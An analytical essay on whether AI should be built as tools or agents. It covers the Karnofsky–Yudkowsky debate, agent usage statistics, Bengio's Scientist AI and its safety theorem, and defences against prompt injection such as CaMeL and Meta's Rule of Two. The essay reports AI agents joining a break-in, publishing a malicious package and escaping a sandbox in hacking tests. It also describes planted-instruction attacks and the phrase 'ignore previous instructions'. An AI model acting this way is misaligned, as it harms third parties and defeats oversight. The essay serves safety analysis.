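Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for keeping a person on line 6. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he reviewed the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked and criticised it for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. His alternative was a more intelligent version of Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

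Karnofsky describes tools and agents as systems that follow two instructions. Both first work out which action would maximise some quantity P, given a body of data D. A tool then summarises the result for a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. He thought nearly all software keeps the two instructions separate, so a programmer could almost always choose the tool version. He expected advanced AI to take that form by default.

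He also answered some likely objections. A tool that needed more data could have a few approved ways to collect it, such as Google queries, and could otherwise report what it needed and why. Its operators could stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. Some people had told him that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of safe AI, so security measures were needed to stop them.

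Karnofsky was right that the two instructions can be separated, just as a model's tool calls are separate from the scaffold that runs them. But this also makes the second instruction easy to add, and the seven lines above are enough to do it. He was less accurate about why people would want agents, since people can want help with everyday tasks without wanting to get ahead of a rival. The reporter who wrote Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* had covered cybersecurity for years and was wary of giving agents access to files and a browser. Within a month, the reporter was using them to fill out expense reports, sort email, book haircuts and report stolen parcels.

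### Two replies

Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky the same year, arguing that "show the user a plan" sounds simple only because it is in English. To explain a plan, a system has to predict what the user will come to believe and choose among possible explanations, so its programmers must decide how to score them. The system may favour a self-fulfilling prediction if they score the accuracy of the user's beliefs, or a useful falsehood if they score the outcome. Some plans also have no explanation that a person could follow. For example, a chess program's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of possible continuations.

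Yudkowsky also denied that most software makes suggestions. Computers move data around their memory without the user's permission, and cars adjust the fuel mixture without the driver's approval. Programmers leave a decision to a person only when the person's judgement is worth the cost and delay. He concluded that building a planning oracle safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent, not that a planning oracle was the wrong thing to build.

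Language models have removed part of this difficulty, because they learned to explain things from human text and nobody had to write a procedure for it. Developers still have to decide what to score, and training on approval has given chat models an incentive to mislead that Google Maps lacks. Yudkowsky's remark about ordinary software has also matched the market better than Karnofsky's expectation that tools would be the default.

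Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 oracle paper, gave a different argument in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. Because the AI is itself one of those resources, the best plan for almost any goal is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and this plan gets better as the AI gets smarter. A less explicit plan might lead people to consult the tool often and always take its advice, in effect running the agent's loop by hand.

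For example, if the price of the Edinburgh ticket changes every hour, the best plan is to watch it and buy when it drops. The woman won't check the price all night, so an honest adviser would recommend that she let a program do it. The tool can give the same advice without having a hidden motive.

In the comments on the post, one reader objected that a tool told to do a limited job and then stop would not create an agent, because the agent wouldn't stop. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan and then stop, and the plan can still be to turn the tool into an agent. He acknowledged that he had shown this only for a toy situation and didn't know how far it generalised. Another reader asked how anyone would prevent people from making a tool more like an agent when each small addition seemed like a good idea at the time.

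The second reader's question describes what happened better than Armstrong's argument does. Developers added search, then code, then browsers and payments because customers wanted them, and they didn't need a model to suggest it. Models do now help extend what agents can do. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6 per cent of the new tool packages published in January 2025 and 62 per cent of those published in February 2026. This shows that programmers use AI to write tools, as they do for other software, but not that the AI steered them towards building agents.

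### Gwern on speed and learning

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will beat tools for two reasons, one economic and one about learning. The economic argument starts from the fact that people want results rather than advice, as when someone asks for directions in order to get somewhere. It then applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest step in a process limits the gain from speeding up the others. If a person accounts for half of the time a trading system takes to decide, improving the rest can at most double its speed.

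The pressure to remove the person who checks the work grows as the AI improves. If a job takes an hour of work and ten minutes of checking, skipping the check saves 14 per cent of the total time. If an AI does the work in six minutes and the check still takes ten, skipping it saves 63 per cent. If the AI does the work in 36 seconds, the saving is 94 per cent.

A person may also stop improving the results. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which players use computers during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among the moves their programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

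Checking an agent's work takes time, but it also prevents losses. Suppose a check costs £5 of someone's time and catches 80 per cent of errors, and an error costs £1,000. If one job in a hundred contains an error, each check prevents £8 of losses on average and is worth doing. If one in a thousand does, it prevents only 80p, and a sensible firm will drop it. But a firm counts only its own losses, so it will tend to drop the check too early when its agents damage somebody else, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

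Gwern's less familiar argument is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose an engineer wants to know, to the nearest kilogram, what weight between 1 and 1,000 kilograms will break a type of shelf. If she can choose each test, she starts at 500 and halves the range each time, so she needs about ten tests. If somebody else picks the weights at random, she may need a thousand or more. Gwern finds the same advantage at every level of an AI system, including the choice of which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute, which examples to train on and which experiments to run.

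He adds what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. This assumes that the agent has learned when acting doesn't help. The agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently hadn't learned this, since the attack didn't improve their scores.

Later developments support part of the argument about learning. Current models do better when they can reason for longer, run code and search. But their broad knowledge came first from predicting a fixed body of text they did not choose. Gwern himself calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", and was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after being trained only to predict text.

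Most of the choices on Gwern's list also have no effect outside the machine. A model can decide which words to focus on, how long to reason and what to calculate, and still only answer questions. His argument is therefore a good reason to give an oracle a calculator, and perhaps web search. It supports action tools only where the system has to change something to learn about it, as in a laboratory experiment.

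### What people install and use

Stein tracked the move towards action in 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27 to 65 per cent over those 16 months, and tools that control a browser or a whole computer accounted for most of the shift. The UK AI Security Institute's blog post about the study gives 24 per cent as the starting figure and doesn't explain the difference. The rise is large either way, but the early figure rests on little data, as there were only about 80,000 downloads in January 2025, compared with 14 million in February 2026.

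Downloads are a rough guide to use because they count installations, not tool calls. Stein could match them to only 3,854 of the 19,388 packages in the study. Each installation counts as one use of every tool in the package, so a package with 20 action tools adds 20 uses even if no agent ever calls them. The figures leave out tools that users switch on inside a chatbot. Stein's action category also includes running code in a sandbox, which may change nothing outside it. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. Developers publish fewer action tools (36 per cent of the total) than perception tools (51 per cent), but they install action tools more often.

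*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared the use of ChatGPT with the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work, over the 28 days to 11 June 2026.

| Users | Share of active users who used Codex | Share of output tokens that came from Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

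The two columns differ because agents produce a great deal of text, even though most people still use AI by chatting with it. Based on the figures for individuals, the average Codex user generated at least 20 times as many tokens in Codex as the average user did in ChatGPT. At organisations, the ratio was about ten. Much of an agent's output is code and commands that people may never read. Token counts therefore measure how much text the systems produce, but not how many people use agents, how valuable the work is or how much it changes.

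The two products also overlap, since much of ChatGPT's use is no longer pure question-answering and much of Codex's is just conversation. In the last week of the study, 21.9 per cent of exchanges in ChatGPT and 60.3 per cent of those in Codex used an external tool.

OpenAI's staff are an extreme case because they make the product, have no limits on how much they use it and attend training sessions on it. The people who wrote the study also work for OpenAI, some as paid contractors. Still, the figures show how fast habits can change when it's easy to switch. In January, Codex produced almost none of the AI text in departments such as law and recruiting. By early April it produced about 20 per cent, and within another month about 75 per cent.

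People are also giving agents longer jobs. In December 2025, 2.1 per cent of individual Codex users made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. In May 2026, 25.6 per cent did. An automated classifier estimated these times from a small sample of users who had agreed to share their data. The figures don't measure whether Codex completed the requests.

Gwern's prediction that people would drop out of the loop is coming true unevenly. During one week in June, 28.6 per cent of Codex users at OpenAI had five or more agents running at once at some point, which leaves little chance to read each step. About two thirds of users at other organisations never ran more than one at a time. Stein also cites a survey in which 68 per cent of those who deploy agents restrict them, typically to at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

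### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that the most capable AI need not be an agent. In his view, AI delivers value by performing tasks, such as translating a text or designing a part. Developers can keep adding services until together they cover everything a general AI could do, including developing new services. Some of these services will be agents, but no single agent with broad goals of its own has to run the rest. Separate systems can also check one another's work, which is harder to arrange inside a single agent. Drexler sees little competitive reason to hand strategic decisions to AI.

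He sees risks in this world. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that good services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and that somebody will probably build them unless others prevent it. He also warns that interacting services might begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

Whether the Codex figures are evidence against Drexler's view depends on the definition of an agent. *Agenty AGI How Tempting* explains that he distinguishes agents from services by the scope of their goals, not by their knowledge. Software is more of an agent when its goals cover many areas and reach far into the future. By this measure, a Codex session that fixes a bug and ends is a service, even if it takes 200 steps without supervision. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that recent "agentic" products support his view because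 they carry out limited tasks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees with much of this. In *Import AI 441*, Clark (2026) credits Drexler with seeing before ChatGPT that powerful AI would first arrive as a collection of services rather than as one independent agent.

Drexler expected specialised components, but the evidence so far is mixed. One general model now translates, writes code and books trains. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he concedes that the technology has diverged far from what he anticipated, though he thinks his overall picture still fits. Specialisation has partly moved from the model to its instructions. Codex users can save a "skill", a reusable set of instructions and software for a particular kind of job. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of weekly users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4 per cent in March to 26.6 per cent in June.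 But tools have become less specialised, with general-purpose ones growing from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads in Stein's study.

Drexler's claim that limited tasks don't lead an AI to seek resources or resist constraints the way unlimited goals would is harder to defend. The tasks in the hacking tests of summer 2026 were limited, yet Claude Mythos 5 tried to get money for a phone number and hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined a break-in. Drexler could reply that the sums were small and that the behaviour would have ended with the task, which is a real difference from an AI that pursues a goal forever. But an agent can do a lot of damage before it finishes a limited task, and users are setting longer tasks.

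## Can a capable system be trained to predict without steering?

The oracle that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom described in 2012 was a finished machine, perhaps with goals of its own, which its operators kept in a box. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, wants to train a machine that never acquires goals. He calls the design Scientist AI, and in June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it.

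The 2025 paper that divides agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence also introduced this design. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as limiting a system's affordances and goal-directedness while making it highly intelligent. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in much more detail and proves a theorem about its safety.

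They trace the danger in current models to "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. A model that learns to imitate people may also imitate their drives, and training on approval then rewards it for its effect on raters. But a system can predict what a liar will do without lying or sharing the liar's goals. A disinterested predictor is a system whose training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions.

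To see how the parts fit together, suppose a regulator of the shaky bank asks for the probability of the statement "There will be a run on the bank this week". The figures below are illustrative.

### Separating claims from facts

Before training, an automated process that Bengio and colleagues call contextualization rewrites every source as statements that are either true or false. It writes direct measurements, computed results and proven theorems as plain facts, and nearly everything else as communication acts, which state who said something, where and when. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is true if he said it. Similarly, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards becomes a true statement about what the Flat Earth Society wrote in 2025.

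Suppose a blogger writes that the bank is nearly out of cash. An ordinary language model learns from the post that such words tend to follow the bank's name, and learns this more strongly if a thousand people repeat the claim. Scientist AI instead receives the fact that the blogger made this claim on Monday. That leaves open whether the bank is short of cash, and a thousand copies of the post add little evidence if they all come from one blogger.

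### Estimating what is true

Developers then train a neural network, the predictor, to estimate how probable a statement is given the evidence. The target is the Bayesian posterior. To calculate it, one gives each possible explanation a starting probability, higher for simpler explanations, then raises or lowers it according to how well that explanation accounts for the data. The training penalty is zero only if the predictor's answer to every question equals the posterior. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for questions about the whole world, so the network can only approximate it.

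A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that might matter to a question. Whenever someone has made a claim, it must include the truth of that claim among them. For the bank, it therefore proposes "The bank is short of cash". Suppose this had a probability of 5 per cent before the post, and that such bloggers make the accusation against 60 per cent of banks that are short of cash and 20 per cent of those that aren't. The probability after the post is

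(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.14

If a bank that is short of cash has a 50 per cent chance of a run, and any other bank has a 4 per cent chance, the answer to the regulator's question is

0.14 × 0.5 + 0.86 × 0.04 ≈ 0.10

The system can show these intermediate statements along with the answer, so the regulator can see that the answer depends on how reliable the blogger is.

### Training that ignores consequences

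Publishing the forecast could change the outcome. Suppose, as before, that a low forecast leaves the chance of a run at 10 per cent and a high one raises it to 98 per cent. An oracle scored on its published forecasts would then get a better score by causing the run.

Scientist AI trains only on data that developers fixed in advance, and no training signal may depend on what a deployed prediction caused. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. The counterfactual oracle also removed the incentive to steer, by rewarding only answers that nobody read, but Scientist AI doesn't need to hide answers. Developers can add the results of published forecasts to the data for a later training run, where they count as ordinary evidence.

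The rule also bars developers from keeping one version of the predictor over another because its published forecasts came out better. A company may find this hard to obey, since it would normally keep whichever version its customers preferred.

A predictor can follow all this and still answer questions about its own effects. Its training includes questions such as "If the system announces 98 per cent, will there be a run?" It learns to answer them from information about banks and frightened customers, and training rewards neither outcome.

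The mathematical version of the rule uses symmetry. For example, a counter might move one step left or right each minute, and move right with whatever probability the predictor announces, if that is between 25 and 75 per cent. Any forecast in that range is accurate, so accuracy alone wouldn't stop the predictor from steering the counter to +5. But if left and right were equally likely beforehand, a consequence-invariant predictor has to treat mirror-image situations alike. Any push towards +5 on one side of zero comes with an equal push towards −5 on the other, so the predictor can't bring the counter to +5 from every starting point. It could still steer the counter to zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap, and add that the protection is limited by how many such symmetries the real situation has.

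### Deciding whether to release the answer

The predictor's answer goes to a scaffold, which determines what to publish. Here the scaffold finds two forecasts that would be accurate once published, 10 per cent and 98 per cent. Developers have to write an explicit rule for choosing between them, which auditors can inspect, and the rule can favour the safer forecast.

The scaffold then applies a guardrail, which uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer being published. It compares the two probabilities in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the harm is a bank run that has a 10 per cent chance of happening without a forecast, publishing a forecast of 98 per cent raises the log-odds by about 6.1, while publishing one of 10 per cent doesn't raise them at all. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the guardrail would block the 98 per cent forecast and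 release the 10 per cent one.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that it would, and a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. Because of the second estimate, the scaffold returns "noprediction". If the chance of harm without an answer were 1 per cent, releasing the figure would have raised the log-odds of harm by about 3.7.

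This comparison assumes that silence is the cautious choice, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Silence about a bank is often not cautious, because if the system publishes figures for every other bank, customers may take the missing figure as a warning.

### The safety theorem

Training a neural network involves chance, because it starts from random parameters and usually takes the data in random order. The same method could therefore produce many different predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its answers, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. Their theorem is

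probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To find R, one would sort all the predictors that the random starting parameters could produce into groups with nearly the same training penalty. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million at every stage of training.

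The proof is only a few lines long because the result follows almost directly from the definitions of C and R. How reassuring the theorem is depends on how small C and R are.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because they consider only harms that need many coordinated mistakes. Suppose the predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. Causing it might require the predictor to misjudge 100 risky replies for each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1 per cent of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

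Whether the mistakes are independent makes an enormous difference here. Neural networks apply what they learn to similar cases, so one systematic error, such as underrating harm that builds up slowly, could produce all 10,000 mistakes. The share of dangerous predictors might then be close to 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They accept that a systematic misunderstanding that happened to favour the harm would be dangerous, but argue that it would be rare because it would tend to conflict with the rest of the data and so raise the training penalty.

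They expect C to be small because of consequence-invariance. A search that reliably finds a rare target needs some sign that it is getting closer, and this training gives no sign of which predictors would cause harm. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident, if they were easier for the algorithm to reach. Researchers could check for this by testing whether the quantities that guide training also help to pick out dangerous predictors among those with equal penalties.

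Nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. If researchers trained many predictors and found a lot of dangerous ones with similar penalties, that would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

The argument also holds only if the ideal predictor, which matches the posterior exactly, is safe with its guardrail. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, but small risks can add up. If each of 500 answers raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, and these effects added together, the probability of disaster would rise from 0.1 per cent to about 13 per cent. Bengio and colleagues suggest a risk budget for the whole series of answers, but leave the details to later work.

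### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only harm that comes from the predictor's own hidden goals, or from errors coordinated as if it had such goals. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse of an honest predictor, as well as scattered honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The guardrail may stop someone who asks about a toxin, but anyone who controls the software can remove the guardrail.

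Another limit is that danger in the theorem is defined by the posterior rather than by what would really happen. If the available data make a new chemical look harmless, a predictor that matches the posterior will predict that it is harmless and will count as safe under the theorem, even if the chemical is dangerous.

The theorem doesn't cover an agent built by putting the predictor in a loop either, which anyone could do. This matters even for LawZero's first intended use, checking the actions of other companies' agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor forecasts the consequences, and the system installs the patch, asks a person or refuses, depending on the predicted risk. The paper recommends combining such a predictor with independent checks on the whole system.

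Suppose the predictor wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000, and its mistakes are scattered at random. An agent that tries 1,000 versions of a harmful action then has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting at least one approved. This can happen even if the predictor has no hidden goal, because the agent's search finds its mistakes. A scaffold can limit the number of attempts, but the theorem does not establish how many are safe.

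Bengio and colleagues also exclude deliberate attacks of this kind and prompt injection from the theorem. They expect contextualization to help against injections, since it turns "ignore previous instructions" into a record that somebody wrote those words. They have not tested this, and an attacker might still fool the program that does the rewriting.

### Can the rewriting work?

So far, Bengio and colleagues have published a list of requirements for contextualization but no finished method. Much of the job is simple, because the process can by default label a doubtful sentence as something that somebody said. But many web pages have no named author or date, and a false statement labeled as fact could distort the predictor's answers about everything connected with it.

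*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post about the 2025 proposal, raises a more basic objection. Researchers have tried for decades to build a formal language that maps onto reality, and the post expresses doubt that this is possible. It adds that a system trained on human text could again learn to play a malicious character. The 2026 design partly answers both points because its statements are in ordinary language and it treats a malicious character's words as evidence about that character, not as an example to follow.

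It is less clear that the predictor would learn the right meaning for a plain factual statement. Outside science and mathematics, nearly all the data would be communication acts, with few confirmed facts of the kind people most want to ask about. The predictor might learn to treat "The bank is sound" as meaning "Respectable people say that the bank is sound". The two statements are usually both true or both false, but a regulator most needs the answer when they differ. The same problem arises with the stolen diamond, where a system can predict the film perfectly without reporting whether the diamond is still there.

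Bengio and colleagues reply that the true meaning best explains the evidence as a whole. If the bank is sound, that helps explain its accounts, its payments and what its rivals say in several languages. A distorted meaning would fit only some of these records. They call this an assumption that needs testing, and suggest comparing the predictor's answers to "x is true" and "someone said x", and checking whether the answers stay the same in translation. They also concede that the network might hold beliefs it can't put into words, which the Explainer would never reveal.

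### Does great capability require goals?

The LessWrong post also argues that the best way to do science is to go out and look for information. Drownings and ice-cream sales rise together, and someone who only watches can't tell whether one causes the other or hot weather causes both. The usual way to find out is to intervene, for example by closing the ice-cream stalls. According to the post, a system that can't act will either fail to learn what causes what or need to borrow causal assumptions from people.

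One commenter replied that such assumptions are easy to find, since causes generally come before their effects and people are usually right when they talk about causes. The response was that this would make the system an index of human knowledge, not a scientist. But a system can also learn from experiments that other people ran, such as drug trials, whose records contain the effects of an intervention.

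Learning only from old experiments would still be slow, as Gwern's argument about the engineer testing shelves suggests. Bengio and colleagues answer that the predictor doesn't have to choose the experiments itself. A scaffold could ask it how likely the shelf is to break at each weight, then test the weight where the answer is closest to 50 per cent. They would also allow searches and other tools, as long as the results are used only to improve the current answer and never to train the predictor to steer events. New documents would be contextualized first.

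This keeps goals out of the predictor but not out of the whole system, because a scaffold that picks its own experiments and runs them is an agent. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of such agents for later. The objection therefore seems wrong that a predictor without goals can't contribute to science, but it is right that the fastest system would include an agent.

Another worry is that a goal could appear inside the predictor without anyone rewarding it. Finding a good explanation takes a lot of directed search, as Yudkowsky said of any powerful question-answerer, and a network might develop a general ability to plan because planning helps it predict. Bengio and colleagues answer that the source of the danger doesn't matter, because a hidden planner could do serious harm only through a long series of coordinated errors, which they have argued are rare. This reply depends on the case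 for a small R, which is weakest when errors have a common cause, such as a hidden planner.

Raymond D, another critic of the 2025 proposal, doubts that the system would need a hidden goal to steer. A powerful enough generator of hypotheses will probably form some about itself, and errors in its picture of the world could have the same effect as a lasting goal. The 2026 design allows for part of this problem, since the predictor now has to model the effects of its own answers. The predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes a deliberate long-term plan harder, but the same network would repeat a consistent error every time even without memory.

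### Can it compete?

The LessWrong post predicts that LawZero will stay behind companies that let their models explore. Bengio and colleagues argue that the design gives up no predictive ability in principle, since one could recover the probability of the next word from accurate estimates of who is likely to say what. They have not shown that this holds in practice.

In an interview recorded in April 2026, Rob Wiblin asked Bengio why the leading companies weren't investing in Scientist AI if it might be more capable than their own models. Bengio replied that they didn't really understand it, partly because he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept them focused on small improvements to their current methods. He agreed that a company falling behind might have more reason to try it.

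He also described how the predictor could become an agent. For each possible action, a program would use the predictor to estimate how likely the action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose based on those estimates. Bengio says the same kind of mathematics can show that such an agent is safe, but the July paper doesn't include that proof. A program that picks the best-looking of many actions will tend to pick ones whose safety the predictor has overestimated, and a proof would have to account for this.

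If LawZero offers the predictor as a guardrail, the predictor has to understand what the best agents are doing, but it doesn't have to outperform them. A weak predictor may not notice that an innocent-looking piece of code opens a way into a hospital's computers, so even a guardrail has to keep up with the agents to some extent.

No full-scale Scientist AI exists. The July paper contains no experiments, and in late November LawZero's research page listed only one experimental paper. It tested whether existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can notice when researchers disturb their internal workings. They could, often with perfect accuracy. The result is relevant to safety because this ability might help a model recognise that it is in training, but the paper doesn't test Scientist AI.

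A cheaper first test would be to train an existing language model further on contextualized data with the new objective. Bengio and colleagues say this could provide evidence about the design's accuracy and safety. The full version, however, is not supposed to start from such a model, which has already learned to imitate people.

LawZero has much more money and computing power than at the start of the year. Wiblin reported that it had raised about $35 million from donors by April, and estimated that a model on the scale of the leading companies' would cost billions of dollars. In July LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA was donating computing resources to train and evaluate the main components at scale. In September LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million.

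Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that the research had increased his optimism "by a big margin". In the April interview he raised the possibility that the system would not come fast enough. He said he knew of no better path, and that with so much at stake it would be irrational not to try.

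## Which limits on tools keep most of the safety, and at what cost?

Scientist AI would need a new kind of training, but a company can make an ordinary model more passive today by limiting its tools. Each limit removes some affordances, so the model can no longer do some of the tasks people wanted it for.

### Stored copies of the web

When a model opens a live web page, its request can carry private data to the page's owner. A company can prevent this by having the model read copies saved in advance, so no request reaches the website.

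OpenAI does this in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people who handle sensitive data. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), browsing in this mode uses only stored pages, and no live requests leave the company's network. The setting also turns off agent mode, file downloads and deep research, a feature that writes long reports from many web pages. Willison (2026), who has criticised many other defences against prompt injection, wrote that Lockdown Mode "looks really good" to him.

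A stored page can still contain planted instructions. According to the help page for OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, these could make an answer wrong, and data could still leak through connected apps. If a page about the rail strike includes an instruction for AI assistants to recommend a certain coach company, the assistant may still recommend it to the woman, but the page's owner won't learn about her interview.

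The main drawback of searching stored pages is out-of-date information. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* recommends stored pages for general research, but not for work that needs the latest news, one particular page, or proof of what a page contained at a certain time. In tests by Suzgun and colleagues, models that couldn't search got far fewer questions about the day's news right, and a day-old copy of the web would probably help them little. It would be good enough for a question about ticket refund rules, which seldom change.

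*Indexed Web Search* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, describes another compromise, in OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. Since June 2026, users have been able to choose a mode that sends live search queries but opens only pages whose addresses OpenAI's server has approved. This should prevent an attacker from making the agent open an address invented to carry stolen data. An earlier post, *Codex CLI Web Search Configuration* (2026), reports that Codex uses stored results by default in its standard sandboxes and live results when the user gives it full access to the computer.

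### Reading tools and permitted lists

A model without action tools can't buy the wrong ticket or delete a file. It can still leak information through its requests for live pages, and a model that reads private files has more to leak. OpenAI therefore rates reading from a trusted app as a medium risk, and writing as a high risk if an outsider might see the result, as with a post on a public page.

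The woman loses a minute or two if she has to buy her own ticket, but a programmer whose agent can't edit files has to copy in every change by hand. Going by Stein's download figures, a strict read-only rule would exclude most of the tools that developers now install.

A list of permitted sites is less drastic. In Codex, users can switch internet access off for a project, or list the sites and the types of request they will allow. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an attack this can prevent, in which a bug report asks the agent to run a script that sends the programmer's latest note about the code to an attacker's server. If that server isn't on the list, the request fails even if the agent runs the script.

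The protection from a list of permitted sites depends on what those sites allow. Willison noticed that Codex's ready-made list included 71 sites that distribute software packages. A programming agent needs these sites, but strangers can upload packages to many of them. In the tests of summer 2026, Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package on such a site, and Kimi K3 found its solution through connections to GitHub that the sandbox allowed.

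Developers can also list permitted functions and limit how the agent uses them, for example by allowing one payment of up to £100 to a railway company. Somebody has to write these rules for each task, and a rule that is too narrow stops legitimate work.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's argument about data theft into a design rule and extends it to agents that change things. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

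- It processes text that an attacker could have written.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. In Meta's example, a travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's private details, so it asks the user to confirm each booking or deposit. It also opens only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones it composed itself. A programming agent with access to a company's live systems could run without confirmations if it reads only material from known authors.

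Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes or false answers, and that a user may confirm a request without thinking. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), a discussion on the forum Hacker News, Willison also objected that the rule lets an agent both read untrusted text and change things as long as it has no access to private data. An attacker could still use such an agent to do harm, for example by making it publish malicious software. Willison added that an exception for this case would make the rule less simple.

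### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a 2025 design, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the three steps in which it works.

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program.
2. As the program runs, a second model, which has no tools, reads whatever the program fetches and extracts the facts it needs.
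3. The software that runs the program keeps a record of where each fact came from, and checks it against security rules before every tool call.

For the woman's trip, the program might look up the trains, have the second model pick the latest one that arrives by two, and buy a ticket if it costs less than £100. If a web page included an instruction for AI assistants to email her calendar to a stranger, the instruction would have no effect, because the program has no step that sends email. Text on the page could still mislead the second model into picking the wrong train.

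Tests of CaMeL found a substantial loss in task performance, although *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* had reported that performance stays "comparable". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. On separate office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, it cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent.

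Most of that improvement came from two older models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5 per cent against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. A company using the strongest models would get much less work done in order to stop attacks that rarely succeeded in this test. The trade looks better against attackers who adapt. They can search for text that fools a particular model, but CaMeL's protection doesn't rely on the model's judgement.

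In each of the few attacks that still worked, one agent read a planted instruction as data and then included it in a message to a second agent, which treated the message as a request from its user. When Peters-Gill and colleagues made the agents send instructions and data separately, no attack succeeded, but scores on the maintenance tasks fell by a further 3.2 points. CaMeL is also slow. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, found that CaMeL took between ten and a hundred times as long as an undefended agent.

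### When the text has to decide the plan

CaMeL fails most often when the agent has to read something before its plan can be completed. If the woman's manager forwards a caterer's email and asks her agent to handle any requests in it, the planning model can't determine in advance whether to pay a bill, send a guest list or both. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that most defences can't support such tasks.

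*Trident* (2026) proposes a defence in which the planning model can revise its plan without seeing untrusted text. It can send questions to a second model that reads the text, and change the plan after each answer. The second model must choose its answers from a fixed list, such as yes or no. A third model writes the rules for the task from the user's request before any model reads the untrusted text. The second model is in effect a low-bandwidth oracle of the kind Armstrong and O'Rourke designed, with the planning model as its operator.

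Ordinary software counts how many bits of information reach the planning model. If the limit is β bits for answers and σ bits for signals such as failed calls, an attacker who controls the email can choose among at most

2^(β + σ)

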